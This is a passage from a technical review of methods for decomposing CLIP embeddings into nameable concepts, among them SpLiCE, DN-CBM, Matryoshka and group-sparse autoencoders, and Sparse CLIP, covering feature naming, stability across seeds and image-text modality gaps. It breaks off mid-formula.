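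The learned rotation also casts doubt on the names. Removing it lowered faithfulness on a video retrieval test from 77.9 to 67.1 per cent, but raised the agreement between the weights and human judgements of similarity from 51.0 to 53.9. Replacing it with an unrestricted linear map gave 79.9 and 48.3. Giving the fit more freedom to move the word directions therefore improves reconstruction but makes the weights agree less with human judgements.

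GRACE's objective does not guarantee that a scorer's output is preserved either. A linear head measures an embedding's position along a fixed direction, so its score can change if all the rebuilt embeddings rotate together, but the isometry term stays the same. Only the term that matches each rebuilt embedding to its original penalizes such a rotation. Peirone and colleagues do not claim that their concepts cause the model's behaviour, and they leave the content that no concept expresses to future research.

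### Reading learned prompts

SpLiCE can also decompose text embeddings that no sentence produces, such as those created by prompt learning. CoOp, a common prompt-learning method, replaces the words "A photo of a" in a zero-shot template with vectors tuned on labelled images. The tuned prompts classify better but are as unreadable as the optimised text vectors in Q16. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) used 10,000 LAION words to decompose the prompts for 11 image datasets before and after this training.

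On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 dropped below rank 100. The change was largest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy also rose most, by 60.3 percentage points. For its class "Annual Crop Land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". Across the 11 datasets, accuracy tended to rise more where the words changed more (r = 0.64), though EuroSAT may account for much of that correlation.

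Kamiya and colleagues warn against concluding that CoOp discards the meaning of a class and finds some stranger signal. The vocabulary contains misspellings and few terms for satellite images. Many of its words are correlated, so the lasso can swap one for another with little effect on the reconstruction, and part of the turnover in words may come from the fit itself. They also did not test whether changing a coefficient alters the classification.

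Kamiya and colleagues also used far more than a short list of words, about 450 per prompt. Their fit reached a cosine of 0.98 after they added back the mean that all the text embeddings share. They did not measure how much of a prompt the ten displayed words reproduce. Decomposing slightly perturbed copies of a single prompt would show how much the word ranking shifts when the meaning stays the same.

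## DN-CBM and MSAE: learning the dictionary first and naming it afterwards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions first, and researchers then look for words that fit them. Its rebuilt embeddings are much closer to the originals than SpLiCE's, but most of its directions have no good one-word name.

### How an SAE learns a dictionary

In 2024, Hugo Fry trained an early SAE on CLIP, using ImageNet images. Its input was the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, at a late layer of a large CLIP vision transformer. That vector comes before the projection into the space that images share with texts. Fry found features for Italy, rain and taxidermy, but the great majority of features were active only rarely and apparently at random. Fry also briefly tried to describe the features with the text embeddings of ImageNet class names, but this failed.

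Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) worked independently of Fry. In *Discover-then-Name*, they applied their SAE to CLIP's final image embedding, which can be compared directly with words. They call the resulting classifier DN-CBM.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a coefficient for every feature, and the decoder adds up the concept directions, weighted by those coefficients. For an embedding z, the usual form is

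w = ReLU(E(z − b) + c)

ẑ = Dw + b

where E is the encoder's matrix, D is the dictionary, b is a learned vector near the average embedding, and c holds one learned offset per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients are never negative, as in SpLiCE. Training adjusts all four quantities over a large set of embeddings to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ

This is SpLiCE's objective, apart from a factor of 2 in the penalty, but here the network learns the dictionary too. Its encoder computes a new image's coefficients in one step, whereas SpLiCE has to solve an optimisation problem for each image. The training needs no labels. Researchers usually fix the length of every concept direction at 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller, without using fewer features.

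As in SpLiCE, the penalty also makes the remaining coefficients too small and removes faint concepts. TopK instead drops the penalty, keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps, but it gives an image of a white cup on a white table as many features as an image of a crowded market.

Both kinds of SAE can end up with dead features, which have a coefficient of zero on every image. A dead feature receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Rao and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and reset dead features every 10 passes. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, did not revive them but counted them. After training with TopK at k = 64, a dictionary of 6,144 features had 335 dead ones and a dictionary of 24,576 had 9,347, so a dictionary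 can have fewer usable directions than its size suggests.

### The nearest word as a name

Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on the images of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, they used 8,192 features. They tried several sizes and penalties and kept the SAE whose rebuilt embeddings did best at zero-shot classification on ImageNet, so ImageNet labels were used to choose the SAE but not to train it.

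To name the features, DN-CBM embeds the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. Each feature i gets the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's concept direction dᵢ. Apart from the offset b, dᵢ is what the decoder would produce if only feature i were active, so the comparison resembles zero-shot classification of an image that contains a single concept. This takes little compute, but it gives every feature a name, even when the best match is poor.

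Rao and colleagues tested the names in a user study with 22 internal participants. They chose fifteen features, five each with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity to their names, and showed participants the twelve images that activated each feature most strongly. Participants found these features more consistent than individual coordinates of the CLIP embedding, and they mostly considered the names accurate. Features with lower cosine similarity to their names were less consistent, and many in the lowest group had no recognisable common theme. Fifteen features out of 8,192 is a small sample, and the images with the highest coefficients are the easiest test. The decomposition of an ordinary photograph consists largely of weaker coefficients, and participants did not see images in which the features were weakly active. In a separate check against human-labelled scene attributes, the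 features did somewhat worse than plain CLIP cosine similarities.

The names also depend heavily on the vocabulary. One SAE had two features named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the features became "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a prominent bridge of each type. Someone who saw only those names beside an aesthetic score might wrongly conclude that the scorer favours Prague when it favours arch bridges.

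In the SAE for the larger ViT-L/14 model, a feature named "bros" was active on pictures of two people, but also on pairs of dogs, rats and cats. Other features were active on images that didn't contain the object they were named after. "Plane" contributed to the classification of an indoor bus station, and "canoeing" was the top concept for a lagoon with no canoe. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP or their own model has learned to associate canoeing with lakes. The feature could also represent calm water among trees and have the wrong name. The naming rule can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses only the feature's direction, not images.

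### A classifier on top of the features

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that bases its decision on a layer of named concepts, so a person can see which concepts led to it. In several earlier versions, developers asked a language model which concepts were relevant to each class and then used CLIP to detect them, but CLIP may not be able to detect every concept on such a list. DN-CBM starts from features that the SAE has found in CLIP's embeddings and uses the same ones for every dataset. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the coefficients, and a penalty on the weights keeps most of them near zero.

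Rao and colleagues compared DN-CBM with earlier concept bottleneck models (LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM) using CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.6 | 41.2 | 68.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP embeddings | 80.2 | 55.1 | 83.1 |
| LF-CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | – | 81.2 |
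| CDM | 79.3 | 52.6 | 80.5 |
| DN-CBM | 79.5 | 55.1 | 82.1 |

DN-CBM's accuracy was at most one percentage point below the linear probe's, but with ResNet-50 embeddings it was less accurate than LaBo on CIFAR100, at 67.5 per cent against 69.1.

These figures show that the coefficients preserve the information that separates the classes. They are not evidence that the names are correct, because the classifier never uses the names, and shuffling them would not change its accuracy.

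DN-CBM's classifier receives only the coefficients, so the contributions of the features account for its score completely, with no residual term. But DN-CBM trains a new classifier, so explaining it does not explain an existing one. To analyse an aesthetic head already in use, one can either multiply its weights by the concept directions and accept a residual, or train a replacement head on the coefficients and check how often the two heads agree.

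Rao and colleagues also counted how many concepts are needed to reach 90 per cent of a class score. They could train classifiers that needed very few, with a small loss in accuracy. The same count for an aesthetic score would indicate whether a short explanation of it is possible.

### Nested levels in the Matryoshka SAE

ReLU and TopK each force a compromise between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to avoid it with the Matryoshka SAE (MSAE), named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, MSAE rebuilds each embedding several times, with a different number of features each time. The encoder runs once. The decoder then works with only the largest k₁ coefficients, then with the largest k₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

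w⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(TopKᵢ(E(z − b) + c))

ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Dw⁽ⁱ⁾ + b

The loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

Σᵢ αᵢ ‖z − ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

In the main experiments the smallest level had 64 features and the largest had all 6,144. A feature that ranks tenth on an image contributes to every reconstruction of it, while one that ranks three-thousandth contributes only to the largest. The highest-ranked features must therefore give a good approximation on their own, and the others add detail. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested uniform weights αᵢ, which are the same for every level, and reverse weights, which fall from 7 for the smallest level to 1 for the largest and so favour short lists. After training, MSAE needs no cut-off and keeps every coefficient that ReLU leaves positive.

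*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related design in which the levels are fixed sections of the dictionary, the same for every image. The first section must reconstruct the input alone, the first two must reconstruct it together, and so on. This is meant to prevent feature absorption. In a toy dataset with 20 features arranged as parents and children, an ordinary SAE's parent feature stayed at zero whenever one of its children was active. In a real dictionary, a "swimwear" feature might stay at zero on pictures of bikinis because a "bikini" feature activates instead. Deleting "swimwear" would then have no effect on those pictures. The MSAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues ranks features separately for each image, so its training does not permanently assign any feature to the general level.

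### What 80 per cent sparsity means for a reader

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained MSAE on CC3M images with CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, and tested it on ImageNet. They report a cosine similarity of 0.99, less than 0.1 of the variance unexplained, and about 80 per cent sparsity. The unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the embeddings around their mean. They centred the embeddings first, so the shared mean does not inflate the cosine similarity.

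Their sparsity figure is the share of coefficients that are zero. The table converts this to the number of active features per image, for dictionaries of 6,144 features. The last column gives the number of features whose names passed all the checks described below.

| SAE | Share of zeros | Active features | Cosine | Variance unexplained | Valid names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 55% | 2,750 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 8 |
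| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 92% | 490 | 0.928 | 0.185 | 97 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95% | 310 | 0.912 | 0.172 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90% | 610 | 0.994 | 0.011 | 134 |
| MSAE, reverse weighting | 83% | 1,050 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 140 |
| MSAE, uniform weighting | 75% | 1,550 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 125 |

The TopK rows have more active features than k allows, presumably because Zaigrajew and colleagues computed these figures without the cut-off.

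An MSAE decomposition contains between 1,000 and 1,600 features, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself, whereas SpLiCE typically uses 5 to 20 words. Larger dictionaries have a higher percentage of zeros but also more active features. With reverse weighting, expanding the dictionary from 6,144 to 24,576 features raises the share of zeros from 83 to 93 per cent and the number of active features from about 1,050 to 1,800.

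One can sort the features by coefficient and read only the top twenty. Reconstruction improves steadily as more of MSAE's features are added in that order, whereas TopK models stop improving soon after the k used in training. But the cosine of 0.99 is for reconstruction from the full list, and twenty features are fewer than the smallest level MSAE was trained on.

On images, MSAE's advantage over the best TopK model was modest. TopK with k = 256 used fewer features, reached almost the same cosine similarity, and produced nearly as many valid names. The difference was much larger on caption embeddings, although all these SAEs had been trained only on images. MSAE with reverse weighting reached a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for TopK with k = 256. MSAE also had 4 dead features, while TopK had 296.

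The accurate reconstruction is valuable for a scorer. A cosine of 0.997 leaves a residual of length 0.08, which can change the score of a linear head with a weight vector of length 5 by at most 0.4. Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained a linear ImageNet classifier on the original embeddings. Its predictions stayed the same on MSAE's reconstructions for 98.7 per cent of images with reverse weighting and 99.5 per cent with uniform weighting. Almost all of such a head's score can therefore be divided among features.

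Most of those features have no reliable name. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the small coefficients to reconstruction rather than meaning. Much of the content that SpLiCE leaves in its residual is here in unnamed features. If the 140 features with valid names were active as often as the rest, about 24 of the 1,050 features active on a typical image would have valid names.

### Why so few names passed

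Zaigrajew and colleagues adopted the nearest-word rule from Rao and colleagues but took the single words of SpLiCE's LAION vocabulary. They knew that the rule always returns a word, so they added three conditions for a valid name:

- The cosine between the concept direction and the word must exceed 0.42.
- It must be more than twice the cosine with the second-best word.
- Each feature may keep only one word, the best match.

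The threshold of 0.42 depends on not subtracting the learned offset b from the word embeddings. Subtracting it, as the way the SAE works would suggest, gave best matches of only about 0.15 to 0.2, whereas good matches were around 0.5 without the subtraction. The researchers chose not to subtract it after looking through examples by hand. The best feature for a word was the same either way in over 95 per cent of cases, so the ranking is fairly robust, but a cosine of 0.42 has no meaning outside this setup.

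Under all three conditions, 140 of 6,144 features had a valid name with reverse weighting and 125 with uniform weighting, about 2 per cent in each case. In the largest dictionaries, which had four times as many features, the numbers fell to 121 and 98.

The nearest word can be a misleading name, as feature 17006 in the dictionary of 24,576 features shows. Its cosine is highest with "hl" (0.45), followed by "hri" (0.44) and "hig" (0.43), so the rule of Rao and colleagues would name it "hl". But the captions with the highest coefficients mention a hawk, a habitat, a harbour, a holiday and a hen, and Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the feature stands for the letter h. The vocabulary has no better entry for the letter, so the rule gives a meaningless fragment that begins with it. The name passes the first condition because its cosine is above 0.42, but fails the second because 0.45 is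 far less than twice 0.44.

The second condition can also reject good names. SpLiCE's vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a perfect feature for the colour blue would have similar cosines with all three. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the low count partly to such near-synonyms and partly to the many vocabulary words that carry little meaning. Synonyms explain only part of the low count, since even without the second condition only 237 features, less than 4 per cent, pass under reverse weighting. Most features fail because no word is close enough. They may represent something that takes a phrase to describe, a visual pattern without a common name, or nothing coherent.

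Names that pass the validity check can still be too broad. One valid feature is named "alcoholic", with a cosine of 0.52, but the captions that activate it most strongly are mostly about beer. Someone editing a scorer through this feature might expect it to cover wine and spirits too. "Smile" (0.59) and "heart" (0.50) fit their examples much better. Zaigrajew and colleagues also studied how changing the coefficients of a few such features affects a gender classifier.

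The table of SAEs also shows that better reconstruction does not guarantee more valid names. The ReLU model with a cosine of 0.999 had 8 valid names, while the TopK model with a cosine of 0.912 had 238. A developer who chooses an SAE by its reconstruction error may therefore get the one whose features are hardest to name. However, very large coefficients may belong to nameable features more often in MSAE with reverse weighting than in this TopK model. In MSAE, 8 of the 21 cases where a coefficient exceeded 15 involved a feature with a valid name, compared with none of 18 in the TopK model.

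### Adding the parent before naming the child

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why nearest-word naming fails for specific concepts. Its SAE has fixed nested sections, so later features only need to add what the earlier ones leave out. If a "turtle" feature is already active, a feature for leatherback turtles can consist of the difference between a leatherback and an ordinary turtle. No word describes that difference, and the nearest word may have nothing to do with turtles.

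Their remedy is to put the parent back before looking for a word. They call feature i a parent of feature j if i is nearly always active where j is. The name of j is then the word closest to

dⱼ + Σ dᵢ + b

where the sum runs over all of j's parents. To find these relations, Wittenmayer and colleagues apply the SAE to patches, the small squares into which a vision transformer divides an image. In whole images, "cow" and "field" occur together so often that one could pass for the parent of the other, but they seldom occupy the same patch. The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 12 on average are active per patch.

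Wittenmayer and colleagues asked a language model, gpt-5-mini, whether the ten highest-ranked concepts for MSCOCO photographs were present, and compared the results with those for random names from the same method's list. The model judged CFM's names present 42.8 percentage points more often than random ones, compared with 26.2 points for MSAE and 20.4 for DN-CBM. The parents may account for only part of CFM's improvement, because the judge was a model and the methods differ in more than the naming rule. The parent relations are also uncertain. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, a second model judge found a clear parent and child in only 376, and agreed with CFM about which was which in 300 of those.

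A linear classifier on CFM's features reached 78.9 per cent on ImageNet and 55.4 per cent on Places365, close to DN-CBM's results. But CFM decomposes patch vectors, which it first smooths using DINO, a vision model trained without text. A CLIP-based scorer receives one embedding for the whole image, so multiplying its head's weights by CFM's concept directions doesn't give each concept's contribution to the scorer's output.

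### Training sparsity into CLIP itself

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train CLIP from the start to produce sparse embeddings, instead of fitting an SAE to a finished model. They argue that SAEs fitted this way lose accuracy, and that most of their features respond only to images or only to text, so words are a poor guide to what the image features mean.

Qin and colleagues widen CLIP's final projection by a factor of 72, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions, and apply ReLU to the result. They keep the contrastive loss and add no decoder, reconstruction error or sparsity penalty. The embeddings still become sparse because ReLU removes negative values. In ordinary CLIP, an image and a false caption can have a low similarity because positive and negative terms in the dot product cancel. After ReLU, no terms are negative, so the similarity is close to zero only if the two embeddings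 share almost no active dimensions. They cite a proof that contrastive learning without negative values is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique for splitting data into additive parts.

In small experiments, using ReLU without the wider projection reduced accuracy, as did replacing ReLU with an explicit sparsity penalty or TopK. The penalty and TopK removed most active dimensions at the start of training, while ReLU let sparsity develop gradually. Qin and colleagues also controlled sparsity through CLIP's temperature, by limiting the factor that multiplies the cosines. This factor is 100 in the original CLIP, and they limited it to 50 in a model called Sparse and 40 in one called Sparse+. The two models had between 280 and 470 active features per picture, depending on the images, which is fewer than MSAE but far more than SpLiCE.

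For the main comparison they trained the ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Six general classification tests, average | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Six fine-grained classification tests, average | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
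| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse models classify images about as well as ordinary CLIP, but they are worse at matching images with captions, especially as sparsity increases. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject, while captions often describe several things. That could be a serious weakness in a safety filter, which should also respond to a nude figure in the background. The wider projection adds 14 per cent to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers do not settle whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

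Their evidence that SAEs reduce accuracy comes from a single SAE from the open-source toolkit Prisma. It takes the class token at layer 11 of a smaller CLIP model as input and was trained only on ImageNet. Using its reconstructions lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.8 to 67.5 per cent. That loss is small, and it may be smaller still for SAEs on the final embedding, since MSAE changed at most 1.3 per cent of a classifier's answers. The argument about features that respond to only one kind of input is stronger. It matters especially for naming, because the nearest-word rule compares an image direction with text embeddings.

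Sparse CLIP does not need that rule, because words passed through the text encoder activate the same features as images. Qin and colleagues name each feature after the words in a 98,619-word vocabulary that activate it most. For most features, they found that these words matched the images that activated the feature most. There are features for "dog", "cat" and "David Beckham". The feature they call "British" is active on pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mostly city names, so the label still required some interpretation. Names can also go out of date during training. The Beckham feature first responded to "goatee" and later to "Ryan Gosling".

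Qin and colleagues compared features without using names by computing the average cosine similarity between the ordinary CLIP embeddings of images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet this was 0.56 for Sparse+, 0.52 for the Prisma SAE and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. Sparse+ does better, but the measure only shows that CLIP gives the images similar embeddings, possibly for reasons that no word expresses.

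A linear head trained on Sparse CLIP's embeddings would be simple to explain, because each dimension is already a feature and there is no residual. But existing heads take ordinary embeddings of about 768 dimensions, so they can't use Sparse CLIP's embeddings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings about their models don't carry over directly to existing CLIP models. A developer would have to switch to the new encoder and retrain the aesthetic or safety head to benefit from the method.

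## Whether retraining finds the same directions, and whether images and text share them

Anyone who names the directions of an SAE assumes that they belong to CLIP and are not accidents of a particular training run. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a second run on the same embeddings with a different seed finds no similar direction, the first direction is weak evidence about CLIP, even if its name suits the images.

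The nearest-word rule of DN-CBM and MSAE relies on the other assumption, that images and text share the concept. An SAE may instead have one feature for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions. The word "dog" would then lie close to the caption feature, and some unrelated word could lie closest to the photograph feature.

### Retraining with a new seed

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are later pairs of image and text encoders, and AIMv2 is an autoregressive model, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They used 600,000 embeddings of MSCOCO photographs and captions.

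Papadimitriou and colleagues first compared five ways of learning a dictionary. Four were SAEs (ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK), which differ in how they set small coefficients to zero. JumpReLU applies a learned threshold to each feature. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so a crowded scene can have more active features than a plain one. The fifth was semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique with non-negative coefficients. For the same number of active features, the SAEs rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than the factorisation did. BatchTopK was slightly more accurate than the other SAEs, and they used it for everything else.

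To compare two dictionaries of c directions, they pair each direction in one with a different direction in the other, choose the pairing π with the highest total similarity, and take the average:

stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/c) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′π(i)

Two identical dictionaries with directions of length 1 score 1. They also compute each feature's energy, which is its average coefficient over the dataset.

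They then trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. The average stability was 0.16, so most directions had no counterpart in another run. But the 512 features with the highest energy held about 99 per cent of the total coefficient weight, and their average stability was 0.92. The other 3,584 features must therefore have averaged no more than about 0.05, which is no better than random directions.

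Common features, such as "red" and "two women", recur when the dictionary is retrained, while rare ones change from run to run. Rare features can still be meaningful. Papadimitriou and colleagues found coherent ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, and suggest that such features contribute too little to the reconstruction for training to recover them reliably.

For a scorer, however, energy is a poor measure of importance. A feature active on one image in ten thousand adds almost nothing to the average coefficient, but it may determine whether a filter flags that image. A developer who wants to edit such a feature should first retrain the SAE several times and check that the feature reappears.

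Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the mixture of training data in seven steps, from five images per text to five texts per image. More text produced more text features, but the features with the highest energy seemed to stay the same. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for stability across seeds, because they judged it from two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 and gave no stability figure. Such maps distort distances, so two features can appear in similar places without having the same direction.

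Dhimoïla and colleagues report the average distance between dictionaries trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 with different seeds, where a lower distance means more agreement. With 4,096 features and about 20 active per input, the distance was 0.07 for a ReLU SAE, 0.31 for TopK and 0.33 for BatchTopK. All three distances were larger with 32,768 features and about 50 active. These distances are on a different scale from the stability of 0.16, but they show that reproducibility depends heavily on the type of SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues also warn that agreement between runs does not make a dictionary correct, since a training method can produce the same wrong answer every time.

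Unstable features may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each SAE feature has a similar counterpart in an independent run, across many models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Groups of unstable features covered the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, but each run divided it into different directions. If CLIP's rare features behave this way, a developer could reproduce the effect of deleting a whole group of related features, even though the individual features are not reproducible.

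### Features for images and features for text

To find out whether images and text use the same features, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a modality score for each feature:

modality score = average coefficient on images / (average coefficient on images + average coefficient on texts)

A feature scores 1 if only images activate it, 0 if only texts do, and 0.5 if both activate it equally. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. The clustering was stronger when each feature was weighted by its energy, with almost all the coefficient weight belonging to features that were nearly exclusive to images or to texts.

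This seems to contradict CLIP's training on matched pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues reconcile the two by looking at pairs of features. Their bridge score for features i and j is

Bᵢⱼ = average of (wᵢ on an image × wⱼ on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The score for image feature i and text feature j is high when i is active on pictures whose captions activate j and the two features have similar directions. An image feature for surfboards had high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. A text feature for "banana" had links to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand and cut up. One concept can therefore correspond to several image features and several text features, with no single feature common to both.

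They also used an embedding's position along each direction to classify it as an image or a text. An accuracy of 1 means the direction mostly marks modality, and 0.5 means it is unrelated to modality. Many directions scored close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though their features each activated only on images or only on texts.

The cut-off that makes coefficients sparse explains why a feature can seem to belong to images alone even though its direction fits both images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the projection effect. Suppose a feature needs an encoder output of 0.30 for TopK to keep it, and the "dog" feature typically reaches 0.33 on photographs of dogs but 0.28 on captions about dogs. Despite the small difference, TopK keeps the feature for typical photographs and drops it for typical captions.

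A feature that no caption activates can thus still have a direction close to the right word. This helps the nearest-word rule, which uses only the direction. DN-CBM and MSAE depend on this because they were trained on images alone. The nearest word is more doubtful for features with high energy, since many of them separate images from texts almost perfectly. These features also recur most reliably, so stability doesn't guarantee that a word will fit.

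### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues dispute the conclusion that separate image and text features carry the shared meaning. They argue that when dictionaries are equally accurate, ordinary SAE training does not favor one whose features represent both images and text. To choose among them, they use the Iso-Energy assumption that if images and text truly share concept k, its average squared coefficient should be the same for both.

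average of wₖ² over images = average of wₖ² over texts

They apply this to an SAE that uses matching pursuit. Its encoder picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that direction's contribution, picks the best direction for what is left, and repeats this a fixed number of times. To the reconstruction error they add a small reward for similarity between the coefficients of an image and those of its caption:

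loss = reconstruction error − β × average cos(w of image, w of caption)

Minimising this is consistent with equal energy, but the reward is stricter because it compares matched pairs. The weight β is about 0.0001. When β was above 0.001, training produced useless features that were active on every input, which easily makes any two lists of coefficients alike.

A reward for shared features could make an SAE learn them even when the data has no shared concepts, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts. They measured how closely the learned features' activity followed that of the true concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the data contained separate image and text concepts, the ordinary SAE scored 0.83 and the aligned SAE 0.81, so the reward did little harm. When the concepts were shared, the aligned SAE scored 0.52 and the ordinary SAE only 0.29,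 because the ordinary SAE learned false single-modality features.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained both SAEs on real embeddings of a million image-text pairs from LAION and added up the bridge scores. The ratio ρ is the total for pairs of features in which at least one serves both images and text, divided by the total for pairs in which neither does. Alignment raised ρ in all six models they tested, including from 0.33 to 4.23 in CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 1.57 to 4.09 in ViT-L/14. The share of variance that the reconstruction explained fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 in the smaller model and stayed at 0.79 in the larger.

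Two details weaken the contrast. First, the test for a shared feature is lenient, requiring only that between 5 and 95 per cent of its energy come from images, though most features score near 0, 0.5 or 1. Second, the baseline is unusually poor in ViT-B/32, where an ordinary TopK SAE reached a ρ of 1.98 without any reward for alignment. Much of the baseline's split in that model came from matching pursuit, and a different kind of SAE would have removed it.

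### Removing what images and text do not share

In the aligned dictionaries, most features were active on both images and text and had moderate energy. A few single-modality features had very high energy, and Dhimoïla and colleagues show that, within each modality, these together act almost like one constant feature. Their directions had an average cosine above 0.9 with each other, no two were ever active together, and in total they were active on about half of all inputs. Nearly every text therefore activates one of a set of near-identical features that mark it as text, and nearly every image activates one of a corresponding set for images. These features account for most of the modality gap. Weaker image-only features were active on book covers, logos and badly cropped pictures, and weaker text-only features on news items and lists of names.

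Setting all the single-modality features to zero almost closed the gap between the centres of the two groups. The table compares the SAE's reconstructions before and after this change. Caption matching is the share of images and captions whose partner ranked first among 256 candidates.

| Measure | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres, LAION | 0.72 → 0.04 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.07 |
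| Caption matching, LAION | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Caption matching, MSCOCO | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that removing the features that only images or only texts activate closes the gap without harming performance. That is roughly true of the larger models, but in ViT-B/32 caption matching fell by 10 to 12 points, so some of the removed features must have carried shared meaning. Reconstructing the embeddings lowered performance much more than removing the features did. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 0.60 for the original ViT-B/32 embeddings and 0.73 for those of ViT-L/14, well above every figure in the last row.

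Subtracting each group's mean, as SpLiCE does, brings the centres together more easily. In ViT-B/32 it even raised caption matching on LAION slightly, to 0.90, but the two clouds of points still had different shapes. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to match the other, stayed at about 0.68 after the subtraction and fell to 0.36 when the single-modality features were removed. A constant offset therefore explains most of the distance between images and text, but not all the differences between them.

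The constant part is harmless for a linear scorer because it only shifts the intercept, but the rest may matter a great deal. Removing image-only features to clean up a dictionary could also remove signs of bad cropping that an aesthetic head uses, and caption-matching tests would not detect the loss.

Shared features are also useful for editing an embedding with words. Dhimoïla and colleagues took pictures of clothes from the FashionIQ dataset and added the embedding of a text such as "is not red but blue" to search for the matching product. With ViT-L/14, a simple distance test could tell the resulting vectors from real image embeddings 95 per cent of the time. Adding only the text's shared features reduced this to 76 per cent, where 50 would mean the two were indistinguishable. The search barely improved, from 0.743 to 0.750. Staying close to real image embeddings still matters for a scorer,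 because it was trained only on those.

### A penalty that joins image and text features

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) also attribute the separate image and text directions to training, in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. An ordinary SAE minimises the reconstruction error of each embedding separately, and nothing in that objective connects a picture with its caption. Because image and text embeddings lie in different regions, separate "dog" directions for photographs and captions can reconstruct both slightly better than one shared direction.

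They call a dictionary split if no image ever shares an active feature with any text, and they prove that one can always improve on it. If an image embedding x and its caption y have a positive cosine, then

x · y = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ of x)(wⱼ of y)(dᵢ · dⱼ) > 0

so at least one image direction dᵢ must point partly the same way as one text direction dⱼ. One can then write dⱼ as a multiple of dᵢ plus a new direction for the remainder. The caption now uses dᵢ as well, so the pair has a feature in common, and the caption needs only one more active feature than before.

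The theorem establishes that a split dictionary is never the only option for aligned embeddings, but not that CLIP works with shared concepts. The proof adds a new direction for every training pair, which would mean about three million extra directions for CC3M. It guarantees only some overlap between the two lists of coefficients, and a shared direction need not stand for anything a person would recognise.

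In practice, Kaushik and colleagues train the SAE on pairs and add a group-sparse penalty. With w for the image's coefficients and u for the caption's, it is

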